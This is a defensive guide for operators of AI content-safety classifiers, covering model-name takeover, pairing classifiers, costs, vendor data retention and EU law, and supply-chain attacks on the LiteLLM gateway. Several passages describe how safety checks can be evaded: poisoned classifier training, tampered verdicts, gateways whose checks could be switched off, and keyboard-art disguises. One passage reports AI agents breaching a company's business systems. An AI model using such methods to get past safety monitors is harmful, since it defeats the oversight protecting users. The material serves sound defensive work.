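Software can request a model by the correct name and still download the wrong one. It usually fetches a model by the maker's account name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain that when a maker deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name again and upload something else under it. If the maker had first moved the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects old requests there, so the software keeps working and nobody updates the code. When someone else registers the old name, the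 redirect ends and the software downloads that person's model.

In a research demonstration, Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names and uploaded models containing a reverse shell under them. When they deployed these models through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, they got access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names open to takeover. Google now scans daily for models whose makers have gone. Operators can guard against this kind of attack by requesting one exact revision of a model instead of just its name, and by keeping a scanned copy in their own storage. A valid signature from the maker would also help.

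But that stored copy isn't updated for new slang. ShieldGemma's text models date from 2024, and the newest Llama Guard in this year's benchmarks is from 2025. Meta also changes the underlying model with each version (*TRACE* lists Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 4 for the four releases), so each upgrade requires new testing and possibly new thresholds. An operator that avoids this work by staying on an old version still controls when its model changes, but the classifier becomes less accurate as users' language changes.

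### The arithmetic of two classifiers

The example service's hosted classifier misses 10% of the 5,000 harmful messages a day and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose the operator adds a self-hosted classifier that misses 20% and wrongly flags 2%, and blocks a message if either one flags it.

If the first classifier misses 10% of harmful messages, the second misses 20%, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. But if the second misses 60% of the messages the first missed, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% get through. Under the earlier formula for shared errors, this is a correlation of about 0.33, which lies between the two averages Gorbett and colleagues measured. So 6% is a more realistic guess than 2%.

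Using both classifiers increases the number of harmless messages that are wrongly flagged. If one classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the other 2%, and their errors are again assumed to be independent, at least one will flag 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 2.98% of them.

| Rule | Harmful messages missed per day | Harmless messages flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted classifier alone | 500 | 9,950 |
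| Self-hosted classifier alone | 1,000 | 19,900 |
| Either may block, independent errors | 100 | 29,651 |
| Either may block, shared misses | 300 | 29,651 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 1,400 | 199 |

If the two classifiers miss some of the same harmful messages, adding the second catches 200 more a day but creates 19,701 more wrong flags, or about 100 for every extra catch. Even if the wrong flags overlapped completely, there would be about 50 for every extra catch. That may be worthwhile for suicide threats but is hard to justify for insults, so an operator could use the "either may block" rule only for the most serious categories.

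Some of the overlap comes from kinds of harm that many classifiers handle badly. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, OpenAI's endpoint missed 26% of harmful prompts and Llama Guard 4 missed 30%. If their errors were independent, 7.7% would get past both. But both did worse on manipulation, where they missed 62% and 50%, and on dishonest conduct such as taking credit for a colleague's work, where each missed 53%. Because of these shared weaknesses, 9.9% would get past both even if their errors were independent within every category. Classifiers also share weaknesses to some disguises. When the prompt's words were drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful requests.

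The operator can measure how much two classifiers' misses overlap by collecting harmful messages that the first classifier missed, running them through each candidate for the second, and counting how many each candidate also misses. This count is more informative than a candidate's overall score, because a weaker classifier can be the better addition if it catches messages the first one misses.

The two can also work in sequence. The self-hosted classifier checks everything, and only messages that score near its threshold go to the vendor. If 5% of messages score that close, the vendor receives 50,000 a day instead of a million. The drawback is that the vendor's classifier can't correct the first one's mistakes on messages that score far from the threshold, because it never receives them.

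### What it costs

These are approximate costs for a 30-day month, for the example service and for one with a twentieth of its traffic:

| Arrangement | 50,000 messages a day | 1,000,000 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | Free, within its rate limit | Free, if the rate limit allows it |
| Microsoft's moderation service, at its 2024 price | $600 | $12,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on a hosting company's servers | $120 | $2,400 |
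| Qwen3Guard 8B on two rented GPUs | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| The same, with half an engineer's time | $9,700 | $9,700 |

The figures for the two open-weight models come from costs that Waibl and colleagues measured in 2026, which imply a rent of about $2.39 an hour for an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. One H100 could handle a million short messages a day if it processed them in large batches. Large batches would delay live traffic too much, though, and a second GPU keeps the service running if the first fails. The engineer's total cost of $150,000 a year is an assumption. Longer messages would raise the cost of both open-weight options.

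On these numbers, self-hosting becomes cheaper than Microsoft's service at about 800,000 messages a day. It never becomes cheaper than OpenAI's free endpoint, so an operator that could use that endpoint needs another reason to self-host, such as privacy or a fixed version. A smaller model would lower the hardware bill but wouldn't save any of the engineer's time. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of harmful prompts, only about two percentage points below the 8-billion-parameter version.

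Paying a company to host an open-weight model is a cheap option between using a vendor's own classifier and self-hosting. The host still receives every message, but the operator can switch hosts without changing models. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is also in Microsoft's catalogue, and according to Microsoft Foundry's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, the model's licence lets anyone use and modify it.

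Human review can cost more than the hardware. Reviewing the 19,701 extra wrong flags a day from the two-classifier example, at ten seconds each, would take about 55 hours. At $15 an hour, that costs roughly $820 a day, compared with $115 a day for the two GPUs.

A small operator can get some of the benefit of a second classifier by keeping the hosted service for live traffic and renting a GPU once a week to recheck stored messages with an open-weight model. At the batch speeds that Waibl and colleagues measured, rechecking 350,000 short messages would take about 40 minutes and cost less than $2. Reviewers would get a list of messages that the hosted classifier may have missed, though too late to block them.

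## Limiting what user prompts reveal to the vendor

A hosted classifier has to receive a message to score it, so every check gives the vendor a copy of something a user wrote. The operator can't take that copy back if it leaks. Operators can reduce the risk by choosing a service that stores little data and by sending it less.

### Why these messages are sensitive

People sometimes tell a chat application things they have told nobody else, and a safety classifier looks for many of those messages. OpenAI's scheme has one category for people who write that they are harming themselves or intend to, and another for sexual content involving anyone under 18. A teenager who reports abuse by a relative could trigger several categories at once.

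The classifier's results can be as revealing as the text. The logs OpenAI keeps to detect misuse of its language models can contain classifier results as well as prompts and answers. A record that links an account to a self-harm score of 0.9 reveals a lot about the account's owner, even if the message has been deleted. If the operator sends an account identifier with each message, anyone who obtains the records can also link months of one person's conversations.

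If a service forwards only the messages its local classifier is unsure about, the vendor receives fewer messages, but they are more sensitive on average. Suppose the example service forwards 50,000 messages a day and 2,000 of them are harmful. Harmful messages then make up 4% of what the vendor receives, compared with 0.5% without the local stage. The vendor also learns that each message looked suspicious. The local stage is still worth having, because a leak of a month's messages would expose 1.5 million instead of 30 million, but the smaller set needs at least as much protection.

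### Where one message can end up

The first lasting copy of a sensitive message, such as "I started hurting myself again after the divorce," may be in the operator's own gateway. AISIX, for example, is a gateway with its own built-in checks. Its document *Guardrail Behavior* warns that usage records from older versions can contain text that custom checks copied from users' requests. Upgrading doesn't remove that text.

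The message then travels to the vendor encrypted, and a server has to decrypt it. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to do this for its US and European addresses, so one of the vendor's suppliers handles the readable text before the classifier does.

A vendor can score a message in a fraction of a second without keeping a lasting copy, but some hosted text services keep one so that engineers can investigate failures. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Language*, a service that finds names and other details in text can keep its input for up to 48 hours, though customers can turn this off.

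Copies that last for weeks usually come from abuse monitoring, in which the vendor looks for customers who break its rules. Microsoft runs automated checks for signs of repeated misuse in Azure OpenAI traffic, and may select a sample of a suspicious customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models do most of this reviewing, and the system stores only the samples that go to human reviewers, who need a manager's approval to see them. Someone who writes about self-harm every night might look like a case of repeated harmful content, so a human reviewer could read the prompts of the user in this example even though no one misused the service.

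User prompts may also end up in the vendor's training data. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in. It did train its classifier partly on de-identified messages from real use, but these could have come from ChatGPT, from customers who opted in, or from before March 2023. Even a de-identified message may reveal who wrote it if, for example, it tells a detailed story about a divorce.

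### What the written terms allow

OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all promise not to train on their API customers' content by default. They differ more in what they store. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* describes its standalone moderation service, and AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* give Amazon's rules. The terms in the table below are from autumn 2026, except those for Microsoft's standalone service, which are from July 2025. The table also includes AISIX as an example of a specialist supplier.

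| Service | Stored to run the service | Stored to detect abuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI's language models | Nothing or the whole conversation, depending on the endpoint and settings | Prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days |
| Microsoft's standalone moderation service | Only blocklists that the operator uploads | Nothing |
| Microsoft's filter in Azure OpenAI | Nothing | Samples of suspicious prompts and answers |
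| gpt-oss-safeguard on Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the operator's settings | Exempt from the 30-day storage of flagged messages that applies to most OpenAI models |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the operator's settings | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days |
| AISIX's built-in checks | Rule names and counts of matches | Not applicable, as the checks run inside the gateway |

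Amazon's two documents set rules for language models and don't mention Bedrock Guardrails, so an operator that uses Guardrails should ask Amazon to confirm in writing what data it keeps.

Many operators also send each prompt to a language model from the same vendor, so the model's terms matter more to them than the classifier's. For example, OpenAI keeps no copy of a message sent to its moderation endpoint, but if the operator then passes that message to an OpenAI model, OpenAI keeps a copy for up to 30 days.

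Customers can ask for stricter terms. OpenAI offers zero data retention to customers it approves, which means it keeps neither their prompts nor the answers. It can withdraw this option for particular models after written notice. Even with zero data retention, it keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

On Bedrock, an operator can set retention to "none". Amazon then rejects requests to any model that requires storage, so calling such a model by mistake results in an error instead of a copy being stored unnoticed. But the setting covers only one of Amazon's data centre Regions, so an operator that expands to a second Region has to set it again there.

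These terms can change within months. In June 2026, AWS documented a retention mode, required for certain models, that let it share prompts with model makers. By November, AWS had stopped sharing prompts and reviewed messages itself where a model's maker required review. This change favoured customers, but the next may not, so an operator should save a dated copy of the terms and compare it with the current version a few times a year.

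Operators can't easily check that a vendor keeps to its terms. Microsoft shows approved customers a setting called ContentLogging, which reads "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off. This helps customers catch a configuration mistake, but Microsoft itself supplies the value. Without confidential computing, in which hardware shields messages even from the vendor's staff, the operator has to trust the vendor.

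### Messages that cross borders

An AWS Region is a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt or Singapore. If an operator switches on cross-Region processing for Guardrails, which costs nothing extra, AWS can send a message from the Region where the operator set up its guardrail to another with spare capacity. The guardrail's configuration stays in the first Region, but prompts and results may leave it, encrypted, over Amazon's own network.

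The possible destinations depend on where the guardrail is, as these examples from AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference* show:

| Guardrail's location | Where Amazon may process the message |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Frankfurt, Ireland, Paris or Stockholm |
| Singapore | Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea or Australia |
| Israel | Israel, or any of five Regions in the EU |
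| United Arab Emirates | The UAE, India, Singapore, Indonesia, Australia, Japan or South Korea |

Amazon describes this as keeping requests within the geography where the data originally resides. That geography is the EU for a customer in Frankfurt, but for a customer in the UAE it can include six other countries with different privacy laws. An operator in the UAE may have told its users that their messages stay in the country.

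A vendor may also store prompts in a different place from where it processes them. If an operator uses cross-Region processing for a Bedrock model whose traffic Amazon retains, the stored copy stays in the Region that processed the request. Microsoft's "Global" deployments can process a prompt in any geography where the model runs, but any stored copy stays in the geography the customer chose. OpenAI lets approved customers store data in the UK, but it may process the messages elsewhere. An operator needs to ask about storage and processing separately.

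### What has leaked, and what hasn't

In November 2025 an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, whose analytics software OpenAI used on the website where developers manage their API accounts. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). It contained no prompts, API requests, passwords, access keys or payment details. So the incident mainly exposed operators' staff rather than the people who use their applications. An attacker who knows who manages an account could send that person a convincing fake email asking for its access key. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel.

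*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems. The agents got in through third-party software, as did the attackers who stole credentials through the gateway LiteLLM.

In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it did not expose conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

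Neither intrusion exposed users' messages, which suggests that both companies store them separately from ordinary business data. This is only mildly reassuring for an operator that buys from a small moderation company, which may not separate its systems as carefully.

A court can also order a vendor to keep messages past their deletion date. On 13 May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered paying customers' API outputs, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. OpenAI had previously kept those outputs for 30 days. If an operator had told its users about the 30-day limit, that information was wrong for more than four months.

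OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order didn't affect customers with zero-retention terms, because the company had none of their data to preserve. The moderation endpoint would also have been unaffected if it already stored no data in 2025.

OpenAI's general duty to save logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep most of what it had already saved. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) exempts saved logs of requests from the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. It also requires OpenAI to keep saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, wherever the requests come from. Most of these domains are small news sites, but the list includes the social network Parler.

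### When the company that holds the messages goes bankrupt

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to include user data in a sale of the business. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that the company had stored every exchange on its servers. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the auction, planned for 1 December, covered the chats of 2.1 million minors, and that the only bidder disclosed beforehand was a company set up a day before it was selected.

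Constantin reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia complained that the company had promised users never to sell this data. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes Maryland's attorney general, who said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

Character.AI ran its own application, but a classifier vendor's logs could become an asset in the same way, and the users whose messages were sold would probably never have heard of the vendor. A US bankruptcy court can approve a sale that conflicts with the seller's privacy policy, after a privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise, so the policy alone is weak protection. Users are better protected if the vendor stores no messages, because it then has none to sell.

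### Sending less, and what it costs in accuracy

The operator can easily remove email addresses and account numbers from requests, since a classifier doesn't need them to score a sentence. It can instead attach a random number to each request and keep the list that matches numbers to users on its own servers. If it uses a new number every time, the vendor can't easily link one person's messages, but it also can't detect a pattern across them.

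Redaction, which replaces names, phone numbers and addresses in the message text, removes more but can also remove what makes a message harmful. If someone posts a stranger's name and home address to encourage harassment, little remains after redaction for the classifier to flag. Removing "she's 14" from a sexual message turns content about a child into content about a person of unknown age, which is a different category. An operator can reduce these errors by keeping ages and by replacing each home address with the words "a home address". It can measure the remaining errors by running the same labelled messages through the classifier with and without redaction and comparing recall.

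Redaction should also run on the operator's own machines, because a hosted redaction service has to receive the original text. A local tool can still let sensitive text through. On some routes, the redaction tool built into the AISIX gateway can't write its changes back into the message, and the gateway then forwards the original unless the operator has configured it to block such messages. The tool also doesn't check uploaded files.

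Another option is to stop resending old messages. Many chat applications send the whole conversation with each new message, and a classifier that checks the full request receives the first message again every time. Over *n* user messages, the number of copies is:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

If the operator sends the full history with each new user message, the vendor receives 55 copies over ten messages, compared with 10 if the operator sends only the latest message each time. If the history also includes the model's replies, the total rises to 100.

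In a conversation with ten user messages, the vendor sees all ten whether each request contains only the newest message or the whole conversation so far. The benefit of sending only the newest message therefore depends on what the vendor stores. Suppose it keeps a random 1% of requests. A message sent once has a 1% chance of being stored, but if each request includes the whole conversation, the first message is sent ten times and its chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the vendor instead keeps flagged requests and flags the tenth, it stores one message when requests contain only the newest, and the whole conversation otherwise.

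The drawback is that some messages make sense only in context. "Yes, tonight" is harmless as an answer about dinner but alarming as an answer about suicide. Sending the latest three user messages each time would be a reasonable compromise, and the vendor would receive 27 message copies over the same conversation.

The AISIX gateway has a setting for this that checks only the messages after the model's last reply. It prevents one old message from blocking every later request, which can happen when the gateway checks the full history. But the gateway still passes the unchecked history to the language model. If users' devices supply that history, an attacker could add a fake model reply after a harmful request so that the request isn't checked. Operators who use such a setting should store the history on their own servers.

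Zero-retention terms make it harder for the vendor to detect misuse spread over several messages, though they don't change the score of any single message. An OpenAI manager gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for its most capable models for this reason, even though it expects the rule to be unpopular. Microsoft also warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

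OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a method in which automated systems look for patterns in messages that stay in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only a signal about the type of risk. The method doesn't yet extend to the moderation endpoint, which already keeps nothing. An operator with zero-retention terms should search for patterns across messages itself, which will require its own protected logs.

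Regional processing shouldn't affect accuracy if the vendor runs the same model everywhere, but it can affect other safeguards. The only moderation model on OpenAI's list of models available by region is "omni-moderation-latest", so an operator that needs a particular region may have to give up the pinned version. On Bedrock, keeping Guardrails in one Region means it can't use spare capacity in others. More checks may then fail at busy times, and an application that fails open would let the unchecked messages through.

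### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to operators in the EU and to operators elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. The operator is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The vendor is normally the processor, which handles the data on the operator's behalf. In *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft accepts the processor role for hosted models in its catalogue, including open-weight ones.

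| Duty | What it means for a hosted classifier |
|---|---|
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | The operator sends only what the check needs |
| Special categories (Article 9) | The operator needs an exception, such as explicit consent, to process data about health or sex life |
| Processor contract (Article 28) | The vendor acts only on the operator's instructions, gets permission for subcontractors, allows audits, and deletes or returns the data at the end |
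| Security (Article 32) | Both protect the data in proportion to the risk |
| Breach notice (Article 33) | The vendor tells the operator without undue delay; the operator usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | The operator assesses high-risk processing before it starts, which probably includes checking messages about self-harm on a large scale |
| Transfers (Chapter V) | Data may leave the EEA only under a legal mechanism, such as an EU finding that the other country protects it adequately, or standard contract clauses |

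These rules still apply to an operator that replaces names with random numbers. As long as it can match the numbers to its users, the messages remain personal data for the operator.

Abuse monitoring makes it less clear whether the vendor is a processor or a controller. A vendor that stores messages to enforce its own rules is partly serving its own purposes, and a processor that decides the purposes of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The operator would then need a legal basis for giving the vendor the data and would have to tell users about it. Using a service that stores nothing for abuse monitoring avoids most of this problem.

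The rules on transfers apply to access as well as storage. If a vendor's employee in another country can read a message held in Frankfurt, regulators generally treat that as a transfer. Microsoft limits human review of Azure OpenAI traffic from EEA deployments to staff in the EEA. However, an operator that picks Microsoft's "Global" deployment may send messages outside the EU and needs a transfer mechanism in place first. Amazon's EU profile for Guardrails keeps processing inside the EU for guardrails set up there.

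The operator's 72 hours begin when it becomes aware of a breach, which can be long after the breach occurred. Mixpanel discovered its intrusion on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. If a classifier vendor's supplier took as long, users might not learn that someone had read their messages until more than two weeks after the supplier did, even if the operator met its legal deadline. "Without undue delay" sets no number of hours, so the operator should write a deadline in hours into the contract and require the vendor to set the same deadline for its suppliers.

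## Preventing and containing a supply-chain compromise

A supplier's warning about a break-in helps more if the operator already knows what an attacker could have reached. Attackers who get into the software around a classifier can read users' messages and, depending on where they get in, steal the operator's access keys or change the classifier's verdicts for one application or for every customer of the vendor.

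### Where an attacker can get in

The client library and the gateway run on the operator's own machines. Malicious code in either one can read every message, copy the keys to every AI service the gateway calls, and give the application a false verdict. For example, the vendor might score a message 0.97 for violence while the application receives 0.02. LiteLLM's *v1.81.14* release notes describe three new checks that run on the gateway itself, so no vendor has a record of their true results.

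Attackers can sometimes get into a gateway without any malicious code. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 internet-accessible LiteLLM gateways. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Anyone who found one of these could probably have switched off its safety checks.

A break-in at the vendor can change verdicts for every customer at once. Nothing changes on the operator's machines, so comparing hashes there would not detect the break-in. If the attacker makes a large change, one of the customers may notice it. An attacker with enough access could also alter verdicts for a single customer, in which case the others would see no change.

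An attacker can also interfere earlier, by tampering with the classifier's training so that it passes content the attacker has chosen and scores everything else normally. Researchers have produced this effect in experiments since at least 2017, and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. If the chosen content makes up one in 10,000 harmful messages, a test set of 2,000 harmful messages has an 82% chance of containing none of it (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). Even if the set contained one, the miss would look like any of the 200 or so expected at 90% recall.

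Self-hosting doesn't remove this risk, because a model file's hash only shows that the file is the one its maker published. Rechecking stored messages with a second classifier is more likely to reveal the problem if that classifier has a different maker, base model and training data. If one classifier passes a cluster of similar messages that the other flags, those messages would be worth investigating.

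### What SolarWinds and XZ Utils showed

Large organisations use Orion, a SolarWinds program, to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the system that built Orion and inserted a backdoor during the build. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds signed and sent out the infected updates, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The signature was genuine, so customers who checked it could confirm only that the update came from SolarWinds. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020.

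The XZ Utils attack relied on a trusted maintainer. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021 and earned enough trust to become a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that could give an attacker control of a server through SSH, the usual program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had reached mainly test and frequently updated versions of Linux, but a few months later it might have been on millions of servers.

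Few operators could have recognized Jia Tan, who had made useful contributions for more than two years, as a threat. But operators can limit what any one component can do if its maintainer turns out to be hostile.

Part of the XZ backdoor was in the files that users downloaded but not in the project's public source code, so reading the source wouldn't have revealed that part. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai article, warns about the same kind of mismatch in its account of the first LiteLLM attack.

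### The first LiteLLM compromise

Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports finding the LiteLLM gateway in 36% of cloud environments. This gateway often calls the safety classifier as well as the language model.

The attack began on 19 March 2026, when a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Developers often run Trivy through an add-on, trivy-action, and choose a release of the add-on by its version label. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group redirected 75 of the add-on's 76 labels to the malicious version. A developer who had chosen an old version number could therefore still get the malware.

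LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in the system that built its releases. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) attributes the break-in to three weaknesses: LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The malicious version of Trivy could read those passwords, and the attackers used what they stole to upload their own packages.

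On 24 March, attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and then 1.82.8 on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that collected cloud logins, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a lookalike address that didn't belong to LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

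That extra file exposed the attack. It launched a new copy of Python, which ran the file again and launched another copy, and so on. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the developer Callum McMahon traced the problem to the package after his machine ran out of memory. The attack might have gone undetected for much longer if the attackers had programmed the file more carefully.

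Sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports at least two hours. At the three million downloads a day that Sonatype cites, there would be about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and about 250,000 in two hours. Both figures are upper limits, since many of those downloads would have been of older versions. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, and operators checking their records should use that longer period.

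The number of victims is also uncertain, partly because the estimates count different things:

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Comparitech, early estimate | Stolen credentials | About 500,000 |
| Hudson Rock, August 2026 | Company web domains linked to a 153 GB archive of stolen data | 2,488 |
| CloudSEK | Exposed organisations | Close to 2,500 |
| eSecurity Planet, August 2026 | Organisations whose credentials may have leaked | More than 2,500 |
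| eSecurity Planet, August 2026 | Automated build systems whose credentials may have leaked | Hundreds of thousands |

The first figure comes from Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands*, and the next two from Markovic (2026), *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. The eSecurity Planet figures are from Ofonagoro (2026), *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. A reasonable estimate is that about 2,500 organisations had credentials exposed, but we can't tell from this how many of them the attackers went on to break into.

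Operators that used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs to run, were unaffected. LiteLLM had pinned the image's dependencies to fixed versions and didn't build it from the malicious PyPI packages. An operator that built its own image that morning without specifying a LiteLLM version could have received the malware.

### The second compromise, seven months later

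After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system, pinned its build tools, began moving to short-lived publishing credentials, and started signing its Docker images. An attacker still published a malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026, this time on both PyPI and the Docker registries.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that LiteLLM published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token, a kind of password for software, that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code.

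The owner's token gave the attacker control of all the company's code, and the attacker used it to collect tokens belonging to two engineers. The attacker then tried to point the release system at malicious code. The approval rules blocked that change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. Releases normally also needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that requirement the same week to speed up releases. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, so the attacker could do both with the stolen tokens.

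Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the requirement anyway. The fixes made after March had blocked the first attackers' method of stealing publishing passwords and uploading packages directly. In October the attacker instead took over the official release system, which ["built, signed and published"](#) the malware.

Signing didn't help for the same reason as at SolarWinds, and pinning dependencies inside the Docker image didn't help because the LiteLLM gateway's own code was malicious. Several of the new defences also depended on the same GitHub account, so an attacker with one stolen token could bypass them all.

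The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Docker images were available longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Markovic lists four affected Docker labels, including "latest" and "main-stable", so an operator who chose the stable label for safety could still have received the malware.

According to Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*, the malware stole the AI provider keys stored in the gateway and ran every time Python started. Singh's *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) explains that the malware also contained a backdoor, which let the attacker send further instructions to an infected machine.

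Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Automated build systems can download the same package many times a day, so this is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models those logins gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin's article appeared on 26 October.

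### Has anyone tampered with a classifier's verdicts?

There doesn't seem to be a public case of an attacker altering a hosted safety classifier's verdicts. The accounts of both LiteLLM attacks describe stolen credentials, and those of the October attack also describe remote access. The October backdoor could have let the attacker change verdicts on an infected gateway, but none of these accounts reports that this happened.

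This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because few operators keep records that would reveal a false "safe" verdict, whereas a stolen cloud login eventually produces a strange bill. Still, there is reason to expect theft to be more common, because stolen keys are worth money to almost any criminal. False verdicts mainly help people who want to get particular content past a filter, and they can often do that more easily by rewording it.

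Operators should protect their keys first. They should address tampering with verdicts through cheaper measures, mainly by keeping a record that would let them detect it and find the affected messages.

### Controls, in the order to add them

The first control is to pin every dependency to an exact version and hash, so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. A version number alone is weaker, as the redirected Trivy labels showed. Pinning has to include indirect dependencies, because other AI packages often install LiteLLM without the operator asking for it, and should also cover Docker images and the tools that build and scan the software. A hash can't show that the original file was safe, so an operator that pins a malicious release will keep reinstalling it.

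Pinning also gives the operator a choice about when to upgrade, and waiting a few days lets other people find the problem first. Here is how a seven-day wait would have worked in the four attacks:

| Attack | Time from first malicious release to discovery | Would seven days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Almost nine months | No |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 34 days | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Hours | Yes |
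| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 80 minutes | Yes |

Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI announcement quoted by Willison. This makes it safer to wait before installing a release, because an attacker with a stolen password can no longer add a malicious file to an old, trusted one.

Delaying updates also postpones security fixes. On 15 October, six days before the second attack, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that users should install a LiteLLM patch immediately. An operator with a strict seven-day rule would have avoided the malware but remained open to those flaws for a week. Publishing a fix can also increase the risk for people who wait, because attackers can use AI agents to work out the flaw from the public patch, as LiteLLM warned when it announced a private channel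 for its most severe fixes. A sensible rule is to wait a week for ordinary releases and let a named engineer approve urgent fixes sooner, after checking that the release is the one described in the security notice.

The gateway's key for the classifier should work only for the classifier, if the vendor allows that, and should have a spending limit. The gateway shouldn't hold administrator logins for the operator's cloud account. Keys should also expire. If LiteLLM's leaked master key had expired after 90 days, it would have been useless when the attacker tried it on day 136. Cloud logins can expire after as little as an hour, and the October attacker apparently took longer than that to start testing them. Short expiry times help less while the malware is still running, because it can steal each new key.

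The fourth control is to restrict outbound traffic. A gateway needs to contact only a few addresses, such as the classifier, the language model and the operator's logging system, and a firewall can block the rest. In March this would have stopped the gateway from sending stolen keys to models.litellm.cloud, an address that someone skimming a traffic log might have taken for legitimate. CISA told a US senator in 2021 that blocking outgoing connections from Orion servers would also have neutralised the malware used in the SolarWinds attack.

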